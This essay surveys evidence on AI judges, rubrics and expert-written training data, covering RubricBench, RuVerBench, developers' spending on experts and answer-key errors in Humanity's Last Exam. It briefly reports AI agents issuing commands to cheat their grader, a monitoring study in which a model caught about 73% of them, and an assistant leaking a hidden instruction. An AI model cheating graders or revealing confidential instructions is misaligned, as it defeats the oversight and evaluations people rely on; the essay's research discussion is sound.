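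Even without reference answers, rubrics written by AI came close to those written by physicians. In a separate comparison of models as rubric writers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, less than a point below the physicians'. The researchers work for Scale AI, so they had no commercial reason to find that AI could replace experts' rubrics. But they could tell that the AI-written rubrics worked only because physicians had written the test's criteria.

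The gap was more than 20 points on RubricBench but at most about three here. One likely reason is that RubricBench contains only hard cases, while this training used ordinary health questions. Another is that the model was small and met only about a third of the standard even after training, so it had a lot to learn from obvious criteria that AI can write, such as recommending the right treatment. A frontier model probably meets those criteria already, so the ones AI leaves out would make up more of what the model still has to learn. If so, physicians' rubrics would help a frontier model more than they helped this one, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with a much stronger model.

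Experts can also write a single rubric for a whole type of task. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, describe how the investment company Vanguard did this for a model that rewrites users' questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained each grade. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked that an AI judge using them ranked rewrites as the experts did. In training, the judge graded eight attempts at each of 79,000 questions, so about 100 expert grades guided more than 600,000 AI grades.

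The trained model found the right documents up to 6% more often than one trained on a simple pass-or-fail reward. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the experts. The new reward also included an automatic measure of the search results, and it gave partial credit, which helps training regardless of who writes the criteria. The questions also came from a public dataset, so they didn't require much knowledge of finance.

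### Learning rubrics from experts' writing

For some kinds of writing, good examples are already public. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from each of a set of selected academic papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. An AI judge then compared the replacement with the original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges, and the judges preferred the model's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. The models' versions also scored higher than the originals on a fixed rubric.

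If the original sections really are better, training on these judgments would make the model's writing worse. Li and colleagues therefore train a model to write rubrics that score the human version as far above AI versions as possible, then use those rubrics as the reward. They report large gains over standard training for academic papers, stories and Wikipedia articles. Since the papers and articles already exist, nobody has to pay experts for new labels.

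This only works if the published text is better than the model's. That is plausible for selected papers, but the AI judges may sometimes have been right to prefer the model's version. A rubric that separates human from AI writing could also reward harmless habits, such as shorter paragraphs, instead of quality. The best test would be whether expert readers prefer the trained model's writing when they don't know who wrote what.

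The method also needs a large supply of expert work. Researchers publish their papers, but banks don't publish their deal models, nor law firms their confidential memos. This may be one reason OpenAI paid former bankers to build spreadsheets.

### Checking a single criterion

AI judges do much better when someone else has written the criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues gave AI judges a long piece of work by an AI model and one criterion, and asked whether the work met it. Their test, RuVerBench, has 2,458 of these questions. The pieces of work include research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and records of coding work, which average about 49,400.

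Two groups of people answered every question independently, agreed on 90.4% of them, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. This took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per question. The scores below give equal weight to met and unmet criteria, so a judge that approved everything would score 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding work |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
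| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model | 85.6% | 72.3% |

The best AI judge matched people on research reports and came within about a point of them on coding. The comparison slightly favors people, because their answers helped determine which answers counted as correct.

It also leaves out the most troublesome criteria. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to check, such as one that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. In real use, someone has to find and fix such criteria, as Surge's experts do when they test each criterion on an AI judge.

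The AI judges mostly erred by accepting work that only partly met a criterion or by adding requirements that weren't there. In one case, the criterion was that a coding assistant shouldn't reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to paste a secret key but quoted one of those instructions as its reason. The judge approved because the assistant had protected the key.

A judge that is wrong about one criterion in ten will give about two wrong verdicts on a 19-criterion rubric. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over the many attempts in training. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict also removes some of them, but it doesn't correct consistent mistakes, such as always accepting partial work.

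Using a different model as the judge might help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had few mistakes in common. Their mistakes overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding.

Accurate checking also costs more. When Peng and colleagues asked judges about four or five criteria at once, every judge did worse on coding work, often by ten points or more. A developer that wants accurate grades for long tasks must therefore have the judge reread the whole record for each criterion.

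AI judges do worse when they have to find the problem themselves. In another part of their paper, Li and colleagues gave models long records of AI agents doing research and asked which commands, if any, were attempts to cheat the grader. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found about 73% of the commands on the researchers' checked list, and about 70% of the commands it flagged were correct. A criterion like "the agent did not read the answer file" would have specified what to look for, but someone would have had to anticipate that trick.

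### From separate criteria to an overall judgment

Even with a good rubric, judges can make mistakes weighing the criteria. In one RubricBench example, a programmer needed complete replacement code. The judge wrote that one answer didn't provide it, then chose that answer anyway because its explanation was better. Calculating the reward from separate verdicts with fixed weights prevents this, because the judge never makes the overall choice. But *Rubrics as Rewards* got its best results by showing the judge the rubric and letting it give one overall score, so fixed weights have problems too.

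Experts don't always agree with one another on overall judgments, so it makes little sense to expect perfect agreement from an AI judge. In OpenAI's *GDPval*, professionals agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons, and the automated grader came close, agreeing with them on 66%. The professionals' rate was no higher than the 73% among InstructGPT's generalist labelers. Professional training doesn't seem to make people agree more about which of two reports is better, although the professionals were comparing much more complex work.

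For HealthBench, OpenAI asked physicians and its AI judge, GPT-4.1, whether responses met certain shared criteria. In five of the seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians' labels more than the average physician did. AI judges could therefore apply medical criteria about as well as a typical physician by April 2025, when GPT-4.1 came out, well before the vendors' fastest growth.

The results for law are much worse. For the JudgmentBench test, practicing lawyers graded answers to legal tasks using checklists and error counts. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) compares how three AI judges and the lawyers ranked different answers to the same task on each item, using a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if a judge and the lawyers put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. No judge averaged above 0.07. On news summaries, two of the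 same judges averaged 0.48 and 0.54.

The three judges were small or specialized. Two are based on a model with eight billion parameters, and the third, Jev, is a commercial system that chooses between options without writing out any reasoning. A frontier model might do much better. Ranking answers on one checklist item is also hard, because most answers may get the same result. The finding is a reason not to assume that a small or specialized judge that works for summaries will work for legal advice, but it doesn't show that AI judges in general can't grade legal work.

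### Knowledge that experts can't easily write down

An experienced banker may see at once that a forecast is unrealistic without being able to list the signs in a rubric. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, and it may be a reason to keep paying experts for direct judgments even if AI learns to write good rubrics.

But AI may be able to work out some of this knowledge from what experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer it from experts' decisions and put it into words that help novices. Sun and colleagues similarly use AI to derive criteria from people's choices, and Li and colleagues use it to derive them from published writing. Vanguard's experts did more of the explaining themselves, but they explained particular examples instead of writing general rules.

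If these methods work for professional tasks, developers could stop paying experts to write rubrics but would still need experts' decisions to learn from. They might need more of those decisions, since Sun and colleagues used tens of thousands of comparisons.

There are also cases that no rubric can settle. Sun and colleagues looked at the 42 RubricBench pairs that both the human and the learned rubrics got wrong. In 18, the preferred answer was a matter of taste, with nothing a judge could check. In another 19, the criteria were suitable but the AI judge couldn't apply them reliably, for example when checking a chemistry calculation with several steps. The other five probably had the wrong answer marked as better.

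The table groups tasks by how well AI judges have done on them so far. Several entries rest on a single experiment, and a stronger model could change them.

| Kind of task | What AI can do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday summaries and conversations | Write and apply the standard, from brief human instructions | AI labels train models as well as human labels do |
| Ordinary health questions | Write and apply it, at least for training a small model | AI-written rubrics matched physicians' in *Rubrics as Rewards* |
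| Academic papers, stories and encyclopedia articles | Write and apply it after learning from experts' work | Li and colleagues' learned rubrics favor the human version |
| Requests that the model should refuse or question | Apply it only, unless AI can learn from human preferences | Human rubrics raised accuracy on safety pairs from 25% to 91% |
| Long research reports and coding work | Apply it; the test used only human-written criteria | The best judges are about as accurate as people in RuVerBench |
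| Finding unexpected cheating in long records | Neither reliably | Claude Opus 5 missed about a quarter of the cheating commands |
| Legal advice | Neither reliably with small or specialized judges | Almost no correlation with lawyers' rankings in JudgmentBench |
| Matters of taste | Neither reliably | Human and learned rubrics both fail, with nothing to check |

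## Whether the spending shows a limit of AI feedback

Experiments on AI judges cover only a few kinds of task, and most of them used weaker models than the ones developers now have. Developers' purchases cover much more. They know how well their newest models can judge, and they still spend billions of dollars a year on experts. This suggests a shortcut for finding the limits of AI feedback:

1. Developers use AI feedback wherever it is good enough, because it is much cheaper than people.
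2. Developers pay domain experts for certain work.
3. So AI feedback is not good enough for that work.

The conclusion that this spending shows a limit of AI feedback follows only if AI feedback would otherwise do the experts' work. But AI feedback means judging a model's output, and developers mostly pay experts to write tasks, answers and rubrics. Both premises also need qualification.

### "Good enough" when compute is expensive

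The claim that developers use AI wherever they can is well supported for everyday comparisons. For example, the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 without new human comparisons. For harder tasks, a developer may pay for an expert who is only slightly better than AI, because the expert's fee is a small part of the task's cost.

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) explains Mechanize's estimate that training on one task uses $2,400 of compute. Mechanize assumes that the model writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, which costs $7.50 at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4. It also assumes that a training run makes 64 attempts at each task, for $480, and that the developer uses the task in five runs.

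Suppose an expert's task costs $1,000 and an AI-written one costs $10. Adding $2,400 of compute to each brings the totals to $3,400 and $2,410. The expert's task is the better purchase if the model learns at least about 41% more from it, even though the task by itself costs 100 times as much.

This depends heavily on the compute estimate. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) puts the cost of training on a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000. If compute cost $100, the totals would be $1,100 and $110, so the expert's task would have to be ten times as useful. Erdil and colleagues also sell expensive tasks, and they predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The people Barber and Denain interviewed some months later mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000.

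Even so, a purchase shows only that the developer expects the expert's work to be enough better than AI's to justify the price, not that AI can't do the work.

### Money that doesn't pay for expertise

Some of what vendors earn has little to do with experts. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, some companies hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites like DoorDash and Uber Eats, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies at about $20,000 each. That is at least $4 million spent on practice environments for models rather than on professional judgment.

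Vendors also use AI. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries (which presumably don't include the experts' pay). So some of what Mercor's customers pay for is work done by AI.

### Why cheaper grading can raise spending on experts

Economists call two goods complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. AI grading replaces human grading, but it may be a complement to human rubric writing.

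Suppose an expert writes a rubric for $500, and the developer uses it to grade 10,000 attempts. Grading costs $200,000 if people do it at $20 per attempt, or $100 if an AI judge does it at one cent per attempt. Using the AI judge cuts the total from $200,500 to $600, which makes it worth buying rubrics whose value to the developer falls between those amounts.

Suppose 20 rubrics are worth more than $200,500 each to the developer, and 20,000 are worth more than $600 each. With human grading, the developer buys 20 rubrics and pays people about $4 million, nearly all of it for grading. With AI grading, it buys 20,000 rubrics and pays experts $10 million to write them. Spending on people more than doubles, even though people no longer do any grading.

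Spending on people could also have fallen. People now earn $500 per rubric instead of $200,500, so the developer has to buy more than 401 times as many rubrics before they earn more in total. The threshold is lower when each rubric is used to grade fewer attempts. With the 320 attempts per task that Erdil and colleagues assume, human grading would cost $6,400 and AI grading $3.20, and the developer would have to buy only about 14 times as many rubrics. But it would also pay $2,400 for compute in both cases, so the total cost per rubric would fall only from $9,300 to about $2,900, which gives the developer much less reason to buy more.

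Few developers would have paid people to grade millions of attempts; they would have left those tasks out of reinforcement learning. Cheap grading made it possible to train on them, which meant that someone had to write the rubrics.

DePue's *A Stargate for Data* gives another reason for demand to rise as AI improves. If a system does 99% of a job, the employer still needs a person for the rest. Data that teaches the last 1% could save the employer the whole salary, so a developer might pay far more for it than for data that raises the system from 50% to 51%. On this account, developers spend more on experts because AI is nearly good enough. The argument is weaker for jobs that people can easily share with AI, such as programming, where a system that does half the work is already valuable.

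None of this explains why a person has to write the rubric. If a model could write one just as well for a few cents, the developer would use the model, and cheaper grading would increase demand for AI-written rubrics instead. So the spending does suggest that developers expect AI to be worse than people at setting the standard for some tasks. RubricBench supports this, since AI-written rubrics did much worse than human ones there. But the spending is very little evidence of whether AI can judge an attempt once the standard exists.

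### Experts as a source of information

A second possibility is that developers pay experts for facts. Foody wrote in November 2026 that professional work depends on two kinds of knowledge that no model inherently has: how people do a task, and how a particular company does it, given its systems, policies and standards.

A bank might require a second signature on every loan above $2 million. A model with perfect judgment about credit would still get this wrong, because the rule isn't in any text available to the model. Once an employee supplies that information by adding the rule to a rubric, a cheap AI judge can do all the supervision.

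DePue argues that even a model that learned perfectly from its data couldn't learn things that nobody recorded. He expects developers to keep buying data however their training methods change, because so much knowledge exists only inside organizations or in people's heads. He also thinks models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at programming if developers had as much data on those fields.

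Developers do buy information that comes without expert judgment. DePue mentions Anthropic's project to scan books, and MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* mentions that Alphabet, Google's parent company, bid for Spirit Airlines' data in a bankruptcy auction.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between data coverage, which improves when developers add knowledge and skills missing from the training data, and data quality, which improves when they add better demonstrations of skills already in it. It is often hard to tell which of these an expert is selling. Forethought's example of coverage is recordings of experts building a financial model step by step, when the existing data shows only finished models. But it discusses OpenAI's project with former bankers, who also built financial models, under quality.

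A lack of information can't be the whole explanation. The AI that wrote the rubric for RubricBench's savings question had all the information it needed to notice that the interest rate was missing, but it overlooked the gap. Foody was also announcing an investment and pitching Mercor to companies outside the AI industry. Mercor still earns most of its money from developers of foundation models, and a model built for millions of users gains little from learning one bank's signature rules.

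The medical experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards* fits the information account better. When the AI had the facts in a reference answer, its rubrics were about as useful as a physician's, and they were slightly less useful without those facts.

### Tests, rivals and large budgets

Developers might also pay people for work that AI could do equally well, for example to get an independent test. A model that writes its own test may leave out the same things it overlooks in its answers, which would make its score too high. But at one environment startup, tests made up less than a tenth of requests.

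Developers are also limited in whose AI they can use, because each leading company's terms of service generally forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models. OpenAI, for example, couldn't openly train on Claude's judgments even where Claude is the better judge. But it can use its own model, and Lee and colleagues found that a judge doesn't have to be better than the model it trains, so the restriction matters mostly where a rival's model is a much better judge.

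Competition is probably a stronger motive. DePue points out that developers can all buy the same chips but can keep their data to themselves. Exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so 75% to 80% of the price pays for keeping them from rivals. According to Barber and Denain, developers also build environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret. Still, the premium for exclusive tasks makes sense only if the work is hard to reproduce, which it wouldn't be if a rival's model could generate it for a few cents.

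Developers can also afford to waste money. Redwood Research estimated that OpenAI would spend about $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic perhaps $6 billion. A twentieth of those budgets would be $1.5 billion and $300 million. A developer buying on that scale might take some time to find out whether every purchase was useful. The Information reports that researchers at some developers sign their own contracts with vendors, which makes careful comparison less likely.

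Developers seem to be choosing what kind of labeling to buy, even if they buy too much of it. xAI cut generalists while it hired specialists, and demand has been moving from mathematics to office work. Waste could explain why the totals are so large, but it doesn't explain these changes.

### Patel's argument from buying one skill after another

The spending might still show a limit in how models learn, even if it doesn't show much about how well they judge. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, has made this argument in several forms.

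Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, discusses companies that build RL environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that there is no point in training models on each program in advance if they will soon learn on the job as people do, without rehearsing every program they might ever use. If models won't soon learn this way, he argues, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge work jobs completely, is not close.

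One reply is that developers only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers will then work out how to make models learn better. Patel answers that an AI researcher doesn't need to know how to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so developers who expected this plan to work soon wouldn't pay to train models on slides. He takes their purchases as a sign that they expect models to keep generalizing poorly.

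Another reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools like browsers, but says that most jobs also require skills specific to one company. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher said they could easily train a model to do that. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

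In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel based the argument on sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to become competent. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, but the difference is 50,000-fold at 10 trillion tokens and reaches a millionfold only at 200 trillion.

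Patel calculates that making models bigger can't close the gap in data efficiency between models and people. The usual formula for a model's error adds one term that shrinks with the model's size and another that shrinks with the amount of data, so even an infinitely large model would eliminate only the first term. By his estimate, such a model could reach the same error with about a tenth of the data, which would still leave it thousands of times less efficient than a person.

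He sees the same inefficiency in expert labeling. Vendors advertise for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files. He says teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning. An educated person, by contrast, doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language.

But Patel also explains that inefficient training can be good business because a developer can spread its cost over billions of uses. If a developer spends $10 million on a skill that customers use a billion times, the training adds one cent to the cost of each use. This weakens his argument from the purchases, because a developer might prefer to pay once for Excel training even if its model could learn Excel on the job. The company-specific skills he considers most important are also hard for developers to buy in advance, so his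 best evidence is what models fail to do at work, and the purchases add less.

DePue draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Chess programs surpassed people without having general intelligence, and he expects models to do the same in most knowledge work once developers have collected enough data. In that case, buying data for one skill after another could automate much of the economy, even if models never learn as people do.

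### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks expert data matters much less than Patel thinks it does. They debated this in August 2026 on Patel's podcast, in the episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt later estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on people who make or label individual pieces of data had stayed at about $100 million a year.

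Greenblatt mainly argues that developers spend much more on researchers and on compute for experiments than on expert data. In the debate, he guessed that they spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. Patel also argued that developers' willingness to pay shows that the data is valuable, and cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt answered that if spending measures importance, compute must be far more important.

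The oil comparison shows why a small share of the budget can be essential, but it concerns losing all the oil, while Greenblatt's claim is about having less expert data. He thinks removing the last two doublings, which would leave a quarter of the data, wouldn't make a huge difference. The Mechanize example is also weak. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes talks about licensing technology and hiring engineers. Google would mainly be paying for people who know how to build environments, which fits Greenblatt's view at least as well as Patel's.

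His second argument is that better methods account for most of the improvement in data. He says RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have learned which ones to build and because AI now does much of the building. His $100 million excludes money spent on that research. He also thinks AI speeds up data production more than it speeds up other research.

Greenblatt believes that most human labeling depends on generally good judgment, and only some of it on knowing more than the model. The rubrics from Surge's experts partly support this, since many of the prompts were about business writing and scheduling. The tax assignments fit his view less well, because finding the hidden problem in a client's files takes professional knowledge.

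He also thinks skills transfer between fields. He says Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields. DePue attributes Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity to focused data collection. Both could be right, because Anthropic's own researchers could have built the tasks with help from AI.

Greenblatt expects developers to prepare models for unfamiliar jobs by training them in many environments where the models have to learn as they go. He gives the example of a large codebase, which a model can now understand in an hour about as well as a programmer who has had a few weeks, though not as well as one who has worked on it for two years. Older models understood only as much as a programmer would learn in a day or so. Patel doubts that this kind of learning will carry over to tasks such as persuading a president or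 running Google. He says a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replies that a quick learner would do fairly well with some time to prepare.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* objects to Patel's assumption that a model learns a skill only from examples of that skill. Surge's experiments suggest that this assumption is too strict. Training a model on customer support in a simulated shop also made it somewhat better at long tasks in other applications, though it still failed about three-quarters of them. Forethought is more optimistic than Patel about fast progress, but it also says that what models learn in reinforcement learning still generalizes only to a fairly limited extent.

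Greenblatt's estimate is a judgment he hasn't tested. It is also compatible with large spending on experts, because expert data can be a good investment without being the main cause of progress. The chief executive of the vendor Labelbox says every leading Western developer spends more than $1 billion a year on training data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*. Cutting that spending from $1 billion to $100 million would save $900 million, or about 5% of the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. If the cut slowed progress by even 10%, most developers would probably prefer to keep paying.

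### How much progress comes from data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into more compute and better algorithms, and count everything that compute doesn't explain as "algorithmic progress." Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer, since it includes better data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for a large part of algorithmic progress.

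His best example compares two open models. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but is far more capable, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to data. Llama 2's developers trained it on mostly unselected web pages, while Qwen3's developers used large amounts of material resembling the tasks in common tests.

Millidge attributes rising test scores to the billions of dollars paid to doctors and people with PhDs to write questions, answers and reasoning aimed at the tested skills. He compares this to expert systems, an earlier kind of AI in which programmers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. Because progress takes so much of this work, he thinks models still lack an ability to learn that true AGI would need, and he now expects AGI somewhat later than he did before. He admits that he offers little detailed evidence, and suggests training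 old and new architectures on old and new data to see whether architecture or data matters more.

A year later, Patel and his collaborators ran an experiment much like this, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined a published model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year, and trained small models on the combinations. They then measured how much less compute the newer versions needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

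This supports Millidge's claim about data but is not evidence about experts. The newer datasets were mostly better selections from the same collection of web pages, and the experiment included no expert-made data. Greenblatt counts this kind of selection as research, because a developer can test filters without hiring experts. The experiment also left out post-training, where developers use most expert work.

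The small scale may also have made model designs look less important. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade came from innovations that help more as compute grows. Patel's team acknowledges that its models were too small to benefit from many of these. The team also suspects that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from worse data.

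So data could explain most progress while paid experts explain only a little of it. Zhu and Kang conclude from their cost estimates that human data will be the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continue. But those estimates compare vendors' total revenue with the cost of final training runs, and don't measure how much the data improves the models.

### What would tell the explanations apart

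Each explanation for the spending implies something else that outsiders could in principle observe.

| Why developers might pay experts | What else should be true | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't judge the work | Experts spend most of their time grading attempts | Mostly false for the known products, though developers don't publish how their spending divides |
| AI can't set the standard | Models learn more from experts' rubrics than from AI-written ones | Little or no difference for a small medical model |
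| AI lacks the information | AI sets the standard well once it has the experts' facts | True in the medical experiment; RubricBench also found failures where no facts were missing |
| Developers want to keep data from rivals | They pay much more for exclusive tasks | True, but this also implies that rivals can't easily reproduce the tasks |
| Developers waste money | They keep buying tasks that no longer help | Mostly unknown, but interviewees describe dropping tasks once models solve them |
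| Models generalize poorly | Each new skill takes about as many purchased tasks as the last | Unknown; Surge's models improved somewhat on tasks unlike their training |

Greenblatt proposed a direct test of how much experts matter. A strong model would build two post-training programs, both with internet access. One would use the best current methods and almost no experts, and the other would use methods from 2024 and many experts. He expects the first to do quite well. But the two programs differ in both methods and experts, so the result wouldn't show how much experts add to current methods. Measuring that would require a third program with current methods and many experts. He also noted that a model might have trouble training another model to surpass it.

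A cheaper test would repeat the medical experiment on a frontier model, using the same prompts with experts' rubrics in one run and AI-written rubrics in the other. If the run with experts' rubrics gave clearly better results, the developer could give the AI the experts' reference answers and repeat the test. Whatever gap remained would be a limit on AI's ability to set the standard, since the rest would have come from missing information. Developers have the models and rubrics for this test and a billion-dollar incentive to run it, but none appears to have published one.

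## What happens when models outperform the experts who grade them

An expert's rubric or reference answer is useful only if it reflects knowledge the model lacks. As models caught up with generalist raters, developers hired doctors and mathematicians, who could supervise harder work. But once a model outperforms the best people in a field, developers can't hire anyone better to grade it.

### Experts who run out of questions

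In 2025 a linguistics expert who wrote tasks for OpenAI told The Information that he used to find three or four tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but found only one or two with GPT-5. "It feels like we're training models to replace ourselves," he said. He is only one person in one field, but the mathematicians in Reboot's essay had a similar difficulty, since they earned nothing when a model quickly solved a problem they had written.

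Expert-written exams also show how fast this is happening. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presented a test meant to be at the limit of human knowledge. The version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. Exact-answer questions qualified only if every model the organizers tried, including GPT-4o and o1, got them wrong. The experts made more than 70,000 attempts, and less than a fifth of these, about 13,000, produced a question that stumped the models.

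On the finished exam, o1 scored 8.0%, GPT-5 later scored 25.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% by early 2026. On GPQA Diamond, an older set of graduate-level science questions, the highest score is 94.2%, according to Mercor's *GPQA Diamond*.

Experts are running out of short questions with definite answers that models get wrong, but they can still easily find long assignments that models fail. The best model passed only 10.8% of the time on Surge's tax assignments. Non-experts can find some failures too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but they were consistently right across a group of four related prompts only 85.8% of the time. Most of the errors were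 in visual perception.

### Wrong answers in an expert-written exam

When every model fails a question, the question may be hard or the expert's answer may be wrong. Choosing questions that models fail therefore also selects for experts' mistakes.

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50, and a developer buys only the questions on which models' answers don't match the experts'. If models solve 85% of the other 950, they miss about 143. The developer buys those and nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because the models' correct answers don't match the experts' wrong ones. About 26% of the purchased questions are then faulty. If models improve and solve 95% of the 950, they miss only about 48, and more than half of the purchased questions are faulty, even though the experts make no more mistakes than before.

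The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had graduate degrees, but the organizers didn't expect them to check every solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used people and AI to recheck the biology and chemistry questions and concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading.

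The exam's makers then described their own audits. They had students from top American universities solve 200 questions in full. Any disagreements were passed back and forth until the students, authors and organizers reached a consensus. The makers used the results to remove or revise similar questions, then audited another 200. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

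| Who checked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| The exam's makers | Sample of 200 from the whole exam | Experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers |
| The exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |

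Much of the difference between 18% and 29% seems to come from how many experts have to object to an answer. The exam's makers argue that a single reviewer may not know about a decades-old paper that supports the answer, and that some questions rest on the question writer's own experiments, which a reviewer can't look up. That is a fair defense of the exam, but it also means that sometimes only the question's writer can tell whether an answer is right.

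The makers also invited the public to report errors, and they plan a regularly updated version of the exam. Fixing the answer key matters more as models improve, because if 15% of it is wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 85%.

In some of the 1,143 revised questions, Alibaba's experts corrected only the formatting or the explanation. GPT-5.2's scores give an estimate of how many had a changed question or answer. After the corrections, its score rose by 38 points on those questions, from 14.4% to 52.5%, and by about 10 points on all the text-only questions. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the text-only questions.

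Many of GPT-5.2's apparent mistakes were therefore mistakes in the exam. But although experts made the final decisions, the reviewers also looked at models' answers when deciding which questions to fix, so the corrected answers may favor the models somewhat.

One of the corrections is debatable. A language model can run faster if a "draft" model proposes words for the main model to accept or reject. The question was what share of the proposals the main model should accept if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly less than all of them, because computer chips round the two calculations differently. Alibaba's experts changed it to all of them, as the theory predicts, but an engineer could reasonably prefer the original.

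A developer that trains a model on a question with a wrong answer key penalizes the model for answering correctly. Models can help find such errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question that no more than one model got right. The researchers still had to compare these questions with the original exam materials to decide whether the answer key was wrong. They found two wrong answers in a high school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on an image or an earlier question.

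### Paid judgments that come from AI

Some contractors avoid having to keep up with models by having a model do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand people. One said that using AI is the quickest way to lose the job and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of their work.

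Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to rate AI output, according to Futurism.

It is unclear how common this is. Geeks Around Globe describes a study estimating that AI wrote between 33% and 46% of the summaries submitted by crowd workers. But the study looked at only 46 summaries, and crowd workers have less to lose than a specialist earning $85 an hour.

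An internal document Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. They look instead for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. Reviewers will catch people who paste in a chatbot's answer this way, but they probably won't catch an expert who asks a chatbot which of two reports is better and then explains the choice in their own words.

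As models improve, experts may be more tempted to have a chatbot do their grading, because its answer may be better than their own as well as quicker to get. The developer might then receive a more accurate label, but it would pay an expert's rate for AI feedback and lose an independent check. If a contractor uses ChatGPT to grade ChatGPT's answers, a good grade may only show that the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

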